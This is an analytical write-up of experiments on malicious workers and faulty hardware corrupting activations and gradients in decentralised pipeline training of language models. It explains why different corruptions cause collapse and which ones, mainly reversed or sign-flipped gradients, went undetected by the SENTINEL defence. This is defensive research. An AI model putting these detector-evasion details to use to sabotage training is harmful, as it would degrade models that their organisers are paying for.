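Corrupting with ones or with random values gives the same final loss on C4 (7.778 nats) and on FineWeb (7.793). On OpenWebText, the losses are 7.820 and 7.821 respectively. The loss therefore differs between datasets but hardly at all between these two corruptions. We would expect this if the later layers had stopped using their input and were predicting from the frequencies of tokens in each dataset.

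The drifting running average, which Dolatabadi and colleagues designed with their defence in mind, raises the loss to the same level. Each corrupted worker sends an old copy of its average (from 22 steps earlier for activations, 11 for gradients), shifted toward the target and with a little noise added. On C4 without a defence, the loss is 7.776 when workers do this to activations and 7.777 when they do it to gradients. An averaged activation contains practically nothing about the current text, so it makes sense that it does as much harm as a vector of ones.

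Runs with matched noise or stale values end about 0.1 nats lower on each dataset than runs with ones or random values. A model that uses only token frequencies can't have a loss below H, so either the models with the lower loss learned something more or H is at or below 7.68. The second seems more likely, and would mean that the models given ones or random values fitted the frequencies slightly less well. Stale values and matched noise resemble real activations, which may make it easier for the later layers to produce stable output.

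The same loss level occurs in normal training. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that early in training, the predictions of four language models approached plain token frequencies before the models began to use context. The corrupted runs return to that phase even though their first 1,000 steps were clean.

Forward corruption must also have changed the weights, even though corrupted workers were still active during validation. A good model that suddenly receives noise processes it as if it were real input and makes confident mistakes, which should raise the loss above the 7.8 nats reached by predicting from token frequencies. To end up at that level, the later layers had to learn to ignore what they received. These numbers don't show whether those layers could still use good input.

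### Why are false gradients sometimes worse?

Corrupting the backward pass with ones, random values, added noise or stale gradients leaves the final loss at 9.4 nats or more. A loss of 10.6 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 40,000. These models predict tokens much less accurately than a table of token counts would.

For three of the four kinds of corruption, the reason is their size relative to activation gradients, which are tiny. One cause is that the loss is an average. A worker's batch has 12 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so if the loss is the mean over the batch, the derivative for any one token's activations contains a factor of 1/12,288. In a separate run, Dolatabadi and colleagues found that the running averages of the gradients kept by different coordinating machines differed by an amount on the order of 10⁻⁷. If a typical gradient value is near a millionth, a vector of ones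 is about a million times too large.

The backward pass is linear in the gradient it receives, so a false gradient a million times too large gives earlier stages parameter gradients about a million times too large. Averaging over eight replicas doesn't help, because the honest replicas' contributions are lost in rounding.

Comparing random values with matched noise is the cleanest test of this explanation. Both replace the true gradient with Gaussian noise, but matched noise has nearly the same spread as the true gradient. On C4, the final loss is 9.60 with random values and about 4.2 with matched noise. Most of the damage from random gradients therefore comes from their size, and hardly any from the missing information.

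A worker that sends back zeros instead of gradients raises the loss by only 0.11 to 0.13 nats. The stage just before it still gets real gradients from six of its eight replicas, and AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, largely compensates for a gradient that is uniformly too small. Stages earlier in the pipeline lose more of their gradient, but they have already trained normally for at least 1,000 steps.

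Among the corruptions that do more harm when applied to gradients than to activations, added noise shows the largest difference, with 3.89 for activations and 10.81 for gradients. Noise scaled to the signal would be very unlikely to cause such a difference, so the noise was presumably of a fixed size, small relative to the activations and very large relative to the gradients.

The results therefore only partly support Dolatabadi and colleagues' view that larger activations allow more harmful distortions. The effect of larger activations depends on whether the corruption has a fixed size or scales with the signal.

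| Corruption | Size of the false values | Forward, C4 | Backward, C4 | More harmful direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | fixed | 7.78 | 10.63 | backward |
| Random values | fixed | 7.78 | 9.60 | backward |
| Added noise | apparently fixed | 3.89 | 10.81 | backward |
| All zeros | error as large as the signal | 11.76 | 3.94 | forward |
| Matched noise | follows the signal | 7.68 | 4.17–4.22 | forward |
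| Signs flipped | follows the signal | 4.57–4.67 | 3.93–3.99 | forward |
| Sign reversal | follows the signal | 4.11 | 3.89 | forward |
| Stale values | follows the signal | 7.68 | 10.16 | backward |

The other two datasets show the same pattern. False gradients do more harm when the corruption has a fixed size. When it is proportional to the signal, false activations do more harm in every case except stale values. Magnitude can't explain the difference in the proportional cases, because the relative error is the same for activations and gradients. The remaining explanations are that a false activation reaches more of the network and that, as described above, corrupted activations were probably still present during validation, when corrupted gradients can't be.

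In the backward runs, the last two stages are honest and receive true gradients, so however bad their input, they should be able to learn token frequencies and bring the loss down to about 7.7. The run with averaged, drifting gradients did end near there, at 7.777. It is still unclear why the others ended two or three nats higher.

Gradient clipping may be the answer. These runs limit the norm of the gradient to 1.0, a standard precaution against a single bad batch. If the limit applies to the model as a whole, one stage with an enormous gradient causes every stage's gradient to shrink along with it. Some rough arithmetic shows how serious this could be:

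- A gradient of norm 1 spread over 574 million parameters averages about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per parameter.
- If false gradients inflate the total norm a millionfold, clipping reduces the honest stages' values to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.
- AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant, here 10⁻⁸. Normally the constant is negligible, but now it is 250 times larger than the gradient, so the honest stages learn at less than 1 percent of their usual speed.

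The last stages would then be almost frozen while the early ones drift at random, and the model would make confident predictions from meaningless input. That fits a loss between 9 and 11. This explanation assumes that the stages share a clipping threshold. Dolatabadi and colleagues give the threshold but don't say whether it is shared. If each stage clips its own gradient, the last stages would keep learning, and the explanation would have to be that their input changes faster than they can adapt to it.

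### Why are old gradients so destructive?

Stale gradients raise the loss by six nats or more, while matched noise raises it by only 0.4. The size of the stale gradients doesn't explain the difference, because they are real gradients from 100 steps earlier and their magnitude should be about right. Their lack of information about the current batch doesn't explain it either, because matched noise also has none.

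Noise points in a new direction at every step, so its effects mostly cancel, while old gradients keep pushing the weights in an outdated direction. For example, if the model predicts commas too often, the gradient pushes the weights toward fewer commas. With a delay of 100 steps, this push continues for 100 steps after the problem has gone, and by then the model predicts too few commas. The correction in the other direction also lasts too long, and the swings can grow.

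For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, we can calculate exactly how old gradients affect stability. Let θ be the distance from the optimum and a the learning rate times the curvature. If the gradient is k steps old, the update is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − aθₜ₋ₖ, which is stable only when a < 2 sin(π/(4k + 2)). This limit falls from 2 with no delay to 0.0156 at k = 100, a factor of 128, so a learning rate that is safe with current gradients can be far too high with old ones.

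Honest replicas counteract this. In the same simple model with a moderate learning rate, training stays stable at any delay as long as more than half of the gradient is current. The stage just before a corrupted one meets this condition, because six of the corrupted stage's eight replicas are honest. But a gradient has to pass through several corrupted stages to reach the early stages, and it stays current only if it passes through an honest worker at each one. After three corrupted stages, the current share is 0.75³, or 42 percent. The delays can also add up, since the old output a worker replays may already have been stale when it was computed.

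This mechanism is possible but not established, because AdamW behaves differently from plain gradient descent and the loss of a 16-layer network is not quadratic. Stale gradients are the only corruption whose effect varies a lot between datasets, which fits this explanation because an unstable run could end at almost any loss. Shortening the delay would test whether the damage suddenly disappears. Dolatabadi and colleagues varied the delay, but only to test how well their defence detects it.

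### Why does flipping fewer signs do more harm?

Oddly, flipping 30 percent of the signs did less harm than flipping 1 percent, in both directions and on all three datasets. In the forward direction on C4, the loss rose to 4.67 with 1 percent of the signs flipped, 4.62 with 10 percent and 4.57 with 30 percent. Flipping all of them, which is sign reversal, gave 4.11.

The size of the error would suggest the opposite. Flipping a share p of the signs at random produces an error about 2√p times the length of the original vector, which is 20 percent of that length for p = 1%, 63 percent for 10%, and 110 percent for 30%. Magnitude can't explain the order either, because a sign flip doesn't change the magnitude of any value.

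The mild effect of a complete reversal makes sense if the model can learn to undo it. Random flips differ from token to token, so there is no rule to learn. But this doesn't explain why flipping 1 percent of the signs is worse than flipping 30 percent. A signal with 1 percent flipped contains strictly more information, since randomly flipping about 30 percent of its signs would turn it into a signal with 30 percent flipped. The best possible model under 1 percent flips is therefore at least as good as the best possible model under 30 percent flips. The cause of the reversed order must lie in how training proceeds or in how the experiment implements the corruption.

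Chance doesn't convincingly explain the difference between 1 and 30 percent flips either. In the backward direction, the difference is only 0.03 to 0.05 nats, not much more than the variation between repeats. But on C4 and FineWeb, where the defence caught no one and each run has a near-repeat, all four runs with 1 percent flips ended with a higher loss than any of the four with 30 percent. In the forward direction, the difference is larger, at 0.09 to 0.13 nats.

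Mislabelled percentages wouldn't resolve it. If "1%" meant that 1 percent of the signs stayed the same, the corruption would be a full reversal followed by random flips of 1 percent of the signs, which would leave exactly as much information as the 1 percent flips alone.

It is even harder to believe that gradients with 99 percent of their signs correct did more damage than zeros. On C4, the loss was 3.98 when corrupted workers sent back these gradients and 3.94 when they sent back zeros. The other two datasets show a similar difference of about 0.05 nats. The flipped signs amount to an error of 20 percent in the gradient, which should be minor next to the ordinary variation between batches, so these runs should have ended very close to the clean one. The description of the corruption may omit something important, such as whether the flips hit the same positions at every step. Errors in fixed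 positions would push training in a consistent direction, as stale gradients do, and honest replicas would have to continuously counteract them.

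## How quickly does training fail, and does it recover?

Lu et al. and Dolatabadi et al. report the final loss of each run, but not how long the damage took. Their loss curves set only loose limits on the time to failure. Narrower limits come from calculating how far an optimizer can move a weight in one step, and from experiments on faulty hardware in which researchers followed the damage step by step.

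### What the loss curves show

Dolatabadi and colleagues plot the training loss and mark the points where six more workers become corrupt. They say some attacks can damage training "within just a few iterations", but don't give a number.

With false activations, the training loss can jump at the first corrupted step even if the weights are undamaged. When a worker sends zeros, the loss on that batch is 11.76 nats. If six corrupted workers are placed at random, on average four or five of the eight routes through the pipeline contain at least one of them, so the average loss rises immediately. A jump after false gradients would be stronger evidence that the weights are damaged.

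In these runs, corruption began after step 1,000 of 5,000, so every collapse took fewer than 4,000 steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues also trained a model on 128 rented cloud machines using SWARM, which routes each batch to whichever workers are available. Without a defence, mixed attacks disrupted that run within 2,500 steps.

Lu and colleagues plot one point for every ten unattacked iterations, which is too coarse to show damage that starts within a few steps. Without a defense, the loss stays high for thousands of iterations, but this doesn't test recovery because the attacks never stop. At an attack rate of 0.5, there is on average only one honest step between two attacked steps.

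### Why "detection speed" is not a time to failure

*SENTINEL* reports a "detection speed" for each corruption, often about 6 steps. This is the average time between a worker's first false value and its ban, and it mostly reflects the rule for bans. A worker gets one violation each time a value crosses the detection threshold, and the system bans it after five violations, or immediately if a value is more than 100 times over the threshold. A worker that crosses the threshold at every step therefore lasts about five steps, regardless of how much harm it does. In the runs of 30,000 steps, the median detection speed was 5.0 steps.

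The table compares the time to a ban with the change in final loss on C4, in nats relative to the clean run.

| Corruption | Average steps to ban | Change without defence | Change with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: zeros | 6.5 | +7.94 | −0.01 |
| Activations: sign reversal | 6.4 | +0.29 | +0.01 |
| Activations: 30% of signs flipped | 70.9 | +0.75 | +0.02 |
| Gradients: zeros | 6.4 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
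| Gradients: ones | 1.0 | +6.81 | 0.00 |
| Gradients: 100 steps old | 7.3 | +6.34 | +0.01 |

Zeros and sign reversal take equally long to detect, although zeros do far more damage.

The last column is the closest the pipeline studies come to a test of recovery, because the corrupted workers are banned and honest training continues. All six runs end within about 0.02 nats of the clean run, which is no more than the variation between repeats. But SENTINEL also limits the damage before the ban. When it flags a false activation, it replaces that batch's gradients with a running average, so the model doesn't learn from the false value as it normally would.

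The run with 30 percent of signs flipped is more informative. A ban required only five violations but took 71 steps on average, so most of the false activations must have passed unflagged. The model still recovered almost completely, which is evidence of recovery from a brief and fairly mild corruption. Neither pipeline study tests recovery from a collapse.

### How far can a weight move in one step?

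The models in *SENTINEL* train with AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its gradient g, and v, the average of g². At each step, it updates

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and then changes the weight by −η·m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. (It also shrinks the weight slightly, which doesn't matter here.) If the gradient is the same at every step, m settles at g and √v at |g|. The weight then moves by about η per step, regardless of the gradient's size.

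The learning rate in *SENTINEL* peaks at 6 × 10⁻⁴, and a typical weight in a language model has a size of about 0.02. A gradient that consistently points the wrong way can therefore shift a typical weight by its own size in about 33 steps (0.02/0.0006). With random gradients, the shift grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

| False gradient | Learning rate | Steps to shift a weight of 0.02 by its own size |
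|---|---|---|
| Same direction at every step | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 33 |
| Random direction at every step | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,100 |
| Same direction, starting at step 4,411 of 5,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁵, falling to zero | about 300 |
| Same direction at every step | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,000 |

The third row uses a start time from the *SENTINEL* runs and assumes that the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the last 80 percent of training, matching the published decay ratio of 0.8.

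The fourth row uses the learning rate of Lu and colleagues and assumes an optimizer of the same kind.

A layer can fail well before its weights move this far, because small changes to many weights add up. Suppose a layer takes 1,024 inputs of size about 1, as in the *SENTINEL* model. With weights of about 0.02, a typical output is 0.02 × √1,024, or 0.64. If all 1,024 weights for that output move by 0.0006 in the direction that best matches one input, the output for that input changes by about 0.5. Real updates average over thousands of tokens, so they match any single input less closely, but this example makes damage within a few steps plausible.

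### What optimizer memory and clipping change

The running average m delays the damage slightly. With β₁ = 0.9, if a steady gradient suddenly reverses, the weight keeps moving in the old direction for six steps and turns around on the seventh. The same delay applies when the corruption stops.

A single enormous gradient has a longer effect. If it is so large that the gradients before and after it hardly matter, the steps that follow move a weight by a total of about 32η for β₂ = 0.999 and about 6η for β₂ = 0.95. With η = 6 × 10⁻⁴ and β₂ = 0.999, one false gradient could move a weight by 0.019, which is almost the typical size of a weight.

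The large value also stays in v and shrinks the honest updates that follow. If the false gradient is 1,000 times the normal size, its contribution to v takes about 6,900 steps to fall to the normal level with β₂ = 0.999, but about 210 steps with β₂ = 0.95. A model could therefore recover slowly even once all workers are honest.

Gradient clipping prevents most of this damage by scaling down oversized gradients, although a clipped gradient can still point the wrong way. In one run without clipping in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026), a corrupted gradient pushed v, the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, to infinity. Every later update to the affected weights was then zero, and training stalled. Correct gradients can't bring v back down, so training can't recover unless someone resets the optimizer.

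Clipping can itself fail if the gradient norm overflows to infinity. The scaling factor then becomes zero, so the optimizer discards the whole gradient, including the uncorrupted part, and updates the weights using only momentum. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that with many replicas, one faulty worker could waste a step for all of them.

### How long can a hardware fault stay hidden?

Defective chips sometimes return wrong results without any error message, a problem called silent data corruption. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). A 2023 study by He and colleagues found that intermittent faults can silently degrade training, according to Altenbernd and colleagues.

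Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained identical models on each of them and on a healthy machine. Healthy machines all gave exactly the same results, so any difference between a failed machine's results and a healthy one's came from a fault.

In pre-training, the faulty machines' loss curves looked identical to the healthy machine's, but their weights drifted steadily away from its weights. One machine made no errors that affected the weights until step 450, and then its model drifted quickly. The drift was about equally fast on most machines, although some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the faults only trigger the divergence and that the training process amplifies it.

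Weights can drift without making the model worse. Two healthy runs that see the data in a different order also end with different weights, and most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines were about as accurate as the one fine-tuned on a healthy machine. The faults were also small, with a worst gradient error of 5.1 percent of the gradient's norm, compared with 20 percent when a worker flips 1 percent of the gradient's signs.

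During fine-tuning on a set of reading-comprehension questions, the loss spiked on three machines. Two of the models recovered and reached 90.3 percent accuracy, against 90.8 percent on the healthy machine. On the third machine, the loss spiked near the end of training, and the final model got every question wrong. Whether a model recovers can therefore depend on how much training remains after a spike.

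*LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent chip faults, criticises earlier work for relying on short experiments, which can miss loss spikes and divergence that appear only in long runs.

### How much does each corrupted step cost?

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during matrix multiplications on a single graphics card, controlling when the faults occurred. After a fault in the backward pass, the size of the weight updates spiked immediately. The training loss then rose gradually, peaked, and settled slightly above its earlier level. Longer faults caused higher peaks and slower recovery.

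Each run trained a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps, and the number of faulty steps varied between runs. The last column shows the rise in loss divided by the number of faulty steps.

| Faulty steps | Final loss | Rise per faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | – |
| 1, at step 500 | 4.30 | not measurable |
| 5 in a row from step 500 | 4.32 | 0.004 |
| 9 in a row from step 500 | 4.35 | 0.006 |
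| About 10, scattered | 4.33 | 0.003 |
| About 100, scattered | 4.77 | 0.005 |
| All 1,000 | 7.38 | 0.003 |

The harm is roughly proportional to the number of faulty steps, with no sign of a threshold below which honest steps fully repair the damage. The smallest increases in loss are uncertain because clean runs vary by about 0.006 nats.

In longer runs of 10,000 steps, a fault began about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. For models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the final loss was 0.08 to 0.12 nats higher than in clean runs. That put the models 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. Since a fault lasted three steps on average, each faulty step set training back 10 to 13 steps. The faults were deliberately severe, placed in the operations and bit positions where they did the most harm.

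Faults in the forward pass, by contrast, sometimes caused small spikes in the loss that disappeared at once, and they had almost no effect on the final loss.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that some forward faults do cause lasting damage. They corrupted 100,000 values at a time on 1 percent of the steps and compared the largest rise in loss with the rise at the end. Faults in a layer's overall output caused large rises that mostly faded. Faults in the attention queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. The size of the initial rise therefore does not reliably predict lasting damage.

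Training failed completely under much denser faults. When Xia and colleagues injected 100,000 false values at a time, 813 times over about 814 steps, two models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters diverged until the loss was no longer a finite number. With only 10 false values at a time, both models finished with a loss within 0.023 nats of the clean run.

### Would a model recover from deliberate corruption?

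The hardware results suggest that a model can recover from a short attack if enough honest training follows, though it would lose some progress. They also suggest that false gradients do more lasting harm than false activations of a similar size and duration. A false gradient has the same effect on the optimizer whether a broken chip or a dishonest participant produced it.

The rates of damage from hardware faults don't carry over to a dishonest stage, because most hardware faults are rare, small and unrelated to one another, while a dishonest stage can send false values at every step and push the weights in one direction. The closest hardware experiment had a fault at all 1,000 steps and ended at 7.38 nats. But that model was corrupt from the start, so the experiment shows that it failed to learn and doesn't measure how quickly a trained model collapses.

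Altenbernd and colleagues restored the clean loss by recomputing each suspicious step with the fault switched off. This works less well against an attacker, because a dishonest worker can send the same false value again. A different worker would have to recompute the step.

After a collapse, the organiser could continue training with honest workers or return to a saved copy of the model. No study has measured how long recovery takes with honest workers. Late in a run, they may not be able to repair the model at all, because the low learning rate limits how far any update, harmful or corrective, can move the weights. In the *SENTINEL* schedule, a weight can move by at most about 0.026 in total after step 4,411.

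Restoring a checkpoint loses only the training steps taken since it was saved, provided that it predates the corruption and includes the optimizer's running averages. It is difficult to know which checkpoints are clean, because the first loss spike may come long after the first false value. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one faulty machine disturbed the gradients throughout training without visibly changing the loss curve.

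## Which corruptions go unseen on the loss curve?

A collapse is easy to notice on the loss curve, but subtle degradation may not be. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Dolatabadi and colleagues tested whether a person or program watching the loss curve would notice an attack, so the answer has to be inferred from the size of the damage and from the attacks that SENTINEL missed. SENTINEL inspects every value that passes between stages, so it has much more information than someone who sees only the loss.

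On this evidence, false gradients of roughly the right size are the corruptions most likely to go unseen. SENTINEL missed several of them completely, and these raised the model's perplexity by 7 to 19 percent.

### What can the loss curve show?

Researchers can compare the loss of an attacked run with that of a clean one, but an organiser has only one run and can't tell what its loss would have been without the attack. Because the loss falls throughout training, damage that builds up gradually looks like slow learning. Random variation is a smaller problem because averaging reduces it. If the losses of single batches have a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the mean of 100 batches is accurate to about 0.02 nats.

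False activations are easier to see on the loss curve than false gradients because they can raise the loss immediately. A mild false gradient only makes the loss fall a little more slowly, with no jump to show when the attack started.

The closest test of automated loss monitoring comes from research on hardware faults, in which Xia and colleagues tried a detector that looks for loss spikes. When each fault corrupted only 10 values, the detector hardly helped. The final loss of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.017 nats above the clean run with or without it, and for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model the gap shrank only from 0.023 to 0.022. Denser faults made unprotected training diverge. With the detector, both models finished training under those faults, but their final losses were 0.115 and 0.125 nats above the clean run.

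A model with a normal loss curve can still be damaged or contain hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted. In *LLM-PRISM*, some faults made the weights drift while the loss curve looked the same as the clean one. GPT-2 Medium models with this drift were less accurate at filling in missing words from children's books and at working out what a pronoun refers to. Other faults made the loss settle above the clean level without producing the invalid numbers that standard monitoring looks for.

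### What did SENTINEL miss?

For each stage, SENTINEL keeps separate running averages of the activations and activation gradients that workers send. It measures how far each new message is from the corresponding average in four ways: the mean absolute difference, the distance after standardising both signals, the share of values with the opposite sign, and the difference between the two distributions of values. It flags a message as suspicious if any of these distances is unusually large or small compared with those of recent honest messages. SENTINEL sets these limits during the first 1,000 steps, when all workers are honest, and keeps adjusting them afterwards.

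This worked well against false activations. SENTINEL caught every corrupted worker on the three datasets except in the added-noise runs, where it caught 79 to 92 percent. It was much worse at detecting gradients with the wrong signs. On C4 and FineWeb, it caught no worker that reversed its gradients or randomly flipped 1, 10 or 30 percent of their signs. The table gives the rise in final loss with SENTINEL on, in nats relative to its own clean run.

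| Corruption of gradients | C4 | FineWeb | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reversal | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.074 |
| 1% of signs flipped | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.217 |
| 10% of signs flipped | 0.163 | 0.172 | 0.194 |
| 30% of signs flipped | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.128 |

These rises amount to 7 to 19 percent in perplexity on C4 and FineWeb. The largest rise on OpenWebText is 24 percent, and SENTINEL was hardly more successful there. The published percentages imply that in the run with 1 percent of signs flipped, it caught 4 of 24 corrupted workers, after about 1,500 steps on average, and banned 29 honest ones. That run ended slightly worse than the one without a defence.

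The misses probably happen because activation gradients vary around zero from batch to batch, so their running average is small compared with any single gradient. Reversing a gradient's sign doesn't change its distance from zero, so the reversed gradient is about as far from the average as the true one. The small average also explains why SENTINEL quickly caught workers that sent zeros as gradients, since zeros are unusually close to it. Activations probably have a more stable, non-zero average, which would make a sign reversal obvious.

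SENTINEL detected only some of the matched noise in the gradients. On C4 and FineWeb, it eventually banned 75 to 79 percent of the workers that sent this noise, but the final loss was still 0.12 to 0.15 nats above the clean run, more than a third of the increase without a defense.

Added noise went completely undetected in a larger model, with 1.2 billion parameters. The final loss was 3.723 nats in the clean run, 3.738 with noisy activations and 3.805 with noisy gradients. The small increase from noisy activations could be chance, but noisy gradients raised perplexity by 9 percent. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, however, SENTINEL caught noisy gradients almost immediately, and without a defence they ruined the model. The noise was presumably weaker in the larger model, so the result doesn't show that larger models hide noise better.

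Noisy activations also escaped detection in a version of the smaller model that compresses the values passed between stages. SENTINEL caught none of the corrupted workers, and the loss ended at 4.32 nats, compared with 4.25 to 4.30 in the runs with false activations where it caught every corrupted worker. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't report the loss for an uncorrupted run of this version, so the exact increase in loss from the noise is unknown.

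### Is the undetected damage negligible?

Undetected attacks raised the loss by more than the measured variation between runs, although Dolatabadi and colleagues call their effect "negligible". They repeated two attacks with five random seeds each, with SENTINEL on, and the final loss varied by ±0.004 and ±0.008 nats. The smallest rise in the table, 0.07 nats, is almost nine times the larger of these. The seeds may understate chance variation, because the two clean FineWeb runs differ by 0.022 nats, but 0.07 is still three times that difference and 0.17 is almost eight times.

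Model size is a more practical standard for judging the damage. The clean 0.6-billion-parameter model ends at 3.819 nats on C4 and the clean 1.2-billion-parameter model at 3.723, a gap of about 0.1. Flipping 1 percent of the gradient signs raises the loss by more than that, so an organiser who had paid for the larger model would hardly consider the damage negligible. The comparison is rough because the larger model has half as many layers and trained on batches of 80 sequences instead of 96.

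The word is fairer in comparison with the collapses that SENTINEL prevents, which raise the loss by 4 to 8 nats. It also fits most of the longer runs. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model for 30,000 steps with half the workers at each open stage corrupted, and its final loss was within 0.01 nats of the clean run's on all three datasets. But only one corrupted worker started a randomly chosen attack in each round, so these runs don't test what happens when many workers keep flipping signs. A smaller GPT-2-type model in the same test ended 0.02 to 0.10 nats above its clean runs. This gap may come from attackers the defence missed or from the defence itself, which bans some honest workers and replaces some real gradients with averages.

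### Do harmful attacks always get caught?

Dolatabadi and colleagues plot SENTINEL's F1 score against validation loss as evidence that it catches the attacks that matter. The F1 score combines the share of corrupted workers that SENTINEL bans with the share of banned workers that are corrupt. They say the plot covers more than 75 setups, and the three tables behind it contain 72 attacks and three clean runs.

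In the plot, undefended training collapses in 33 of the 72 setups, with the loss rising by nearly four nats or more. SENTINEL catches every corrupted worker in those 33 setups. It also bans some honest workers, but its F1 score never falls below 92 percent.

In the other 39 setups, the loss rises by less than one nat, and the size of the rise poorly predicts whether SENTINEL detects the corruption. On C4, sending zeros as gradients raises the loss by 0.12 nats without a defence, and SENTINEL catches every worker that does it. Flipping 1 percent of the gradient signs raises the loss by 0.16 nats, and SENTINEL catches none of the workers that do it. Detection here depends on whether the corruption changes one of the four distances.

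The 72 points also aren't a random sample of possible attacks, because the researchers chose the corruptions in advance. A real attacker would look for the most harmful corruption that stays undetected. Dolatabadi and colleagues tried one corruption meant to evade detection, the drifting running average, and SENTINEL caught it every time. But an averaged message lacks the normal variation between batches, which may have made it easy to spot. Undetected corruption raised the loss by at most 0.2 nats in these experiments, but other corruptions could raise it more, since nobody has searched systematically for the worst one that SENTINEL would miss.

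### What does the theorem guarantee?

Dolatabadi and colleagues also have a theoretical argument. They offer a theorem that undetected workers can shift the end point of training only by a bounded amount. In its full form, it limits the average squared size of the gradient over T steps:

(1/T) Σ E‖∇L(θₜ)‖² ≤ (L₀ − L\*)/(αT) + (C₂ζ² + Dσ²)/α

Here L₀ is the starting loss, L\* is a lower bound on the loss, and σ² is the ordinary noise in the gradients. α, C₂ and D are constants that depend on the training settings. ζ represents the attack and is the largest error that undetected workers can cause in a stage's parameter gradient. As training gets longer, the first term on the right shrinks toward zero and the second remains.

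The value of ζ comes from the detection threshold τ:

ζ = γ · G · τ / (L_Ω(1 + γ))

As before, γ is the corrupted share and G measures how strongly the layers amplify an error. L_Ω limits how much SENTINEL's distance measure can change when its inputs change. A stricter threshold makes ζ smaller, which reduces the possible damage.

The proof shows that a small enough falsification keeps the distance below the threshold, so the worker goes undetected. The theorem requires the converse, that every undetected falsification is small, which doesn't follow. Suppose the running average is exactly zero. A gradient g and its reversal −g are then equally far from the average, however large g is. The falsification is twice the size of the true gradient, but a detector that measures only distance from the average can't detect it. Something close to this probably explains why SENTINEL missed the reversed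 gradients.

Even if the gap could be closed, the theorem would promise less than it seems to:

- It limits the size of the gradient and not the loss. A small gradient means that training has nearly stopped making progress, which can also happen at a bad model.
- A bounded amount can still be large. G is a product over the later stages, so if each of ten stages amplified an error by 1.5, the total would be a factor of 58. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't estimate G for their models, so the bound can't be converted into nats.
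- The proof assumes momentum SGD and a fixed threshold, while the experiments used AdamW and an adjustable one.

A loss 0.17 nats above the clean run is compatible with such a bound, so the theorem can't show whether undetected damage is negligible. The measurements suggest that it sometimes isn't.

### How does averaging hide a bad route?

The reported loss is usually a mean over many batches that took different routes through the pipeline. If one of eight routes has a corrupted stage, the mean rises by only an eighth of the extra loss on that route. The table assumes the honest routes have a loss of 3.82 nats, as in the clean run on C4.

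| Loss on the bad route | Extra loss on that route | Mean over 8 routes | Mean over 64 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.98 | 0.16 | 3.84 | 3.82 |
| 4.62 | 0.80 | 3.92 | 3.83 |
| 7.80 | 3.98 | 4.32 | 3.88 |

With eight routes, an extra 0.16 nats of loss on the bad one raises the mean loss by 0.02, about the difference between the two clean FineWeb runs. If the model loses all use of context on one route, the mean rises by half a nat, which is easy to see when it happens suddenly. With 64 routes, the same failure raises the mean by only 0.06.

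Averaging the loss across routes hides damage only while the damage is limited to one route. The replicas of a stage share their weights, so lasting damage affects every route. It shows up in full in the mean loss, but by then no undamaged route is left for comparison.

Averaging the parameter gradients also dilutes errors before they reach the weights. In *LLM-PRISM*, which used 16 graphics cards that each held the whole model, faulty weight gradients on one card had little effect on the final perplexity. Faulty activations and activation gradients did more harm, probably mainly because they spread to other layers, while a faulty weight gradient affects only one. *LLM-PRISM* attributes the difference to these errors acting before the averaging and so not being diluted. That can't fully explain it, because they harm the weights only through weight gradients, which the cards also average.

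### Can comparing routes reveal the attacker?

A coordinator can avoid the dilution by recording the loss of each route separately. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib et al., 2025) proposes this for a pipeline network that pays its participants, called miners, in cryptocurrency tokens. The coordinator sends each sample along a random route and records the route and the loss. It then averages the losses of all the samples that each miner handled and looks for miners with an unusually high average.

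Random routing is essential for identifying which worker is at fault. In the fixed grid of the *SENTINEL* experiments, all the workers on a route handle the same batches, so they would all have the same average.

Quinque and colleagues tested the idea only in a toy simulation, without training a model. They simulated five layers with five miners each and drew the losses from a normal distribution with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. They assumed that a malicious miner on the route raises both the mean and the standard deviation by 10 percent. The malicious miners stood out clearly, while honest miners in the same layer looked better than average.

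Both results follow from the assumptions. With a single malicious miner, the expected averages are:

- 4.95 for the malicious miner, since every sample it handles has the higher loss
- 4.50 for the honest miners in its layer, since their samples never pass through it
- 4.59 for the miners in other layers, since a fifth of their samples do

The simulation shows that the method can find a miner who adds 0.45 nats to the loss, but it doesn't show that real attackers add that much. Quinque and colleagues expect the real increase to be much larger. They are right about cases where training collapses, but mild corruption can add far less. In the *SENTINEL* experiments, noisy activations raised the loss by only about 2 percent without a defence, even though most routes had several corrupted workers.

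Smaller effects would take more data to detect. With the same standard deviation of 0.2, a miner who adds 0.45 nats can be detected after a few samples, but detecting one who adds 0.02 nats at three standard errors would take roughly 900. A long run has many more samples than that, so comparing routes could in principle reveal even mild forward corruption. This would require that losses be reported honestly and that miners in different layers be unable to coordinate, as Quinque and colleagues point out.

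More samples wouldn't help the method detect false gradients. A false gradient doesn't change the loss of the sample it belongs to, and the damage it does to the weights affects all routes alike. The method would therefore miss the same reversed and flipped gradients that SENTINEL missed.

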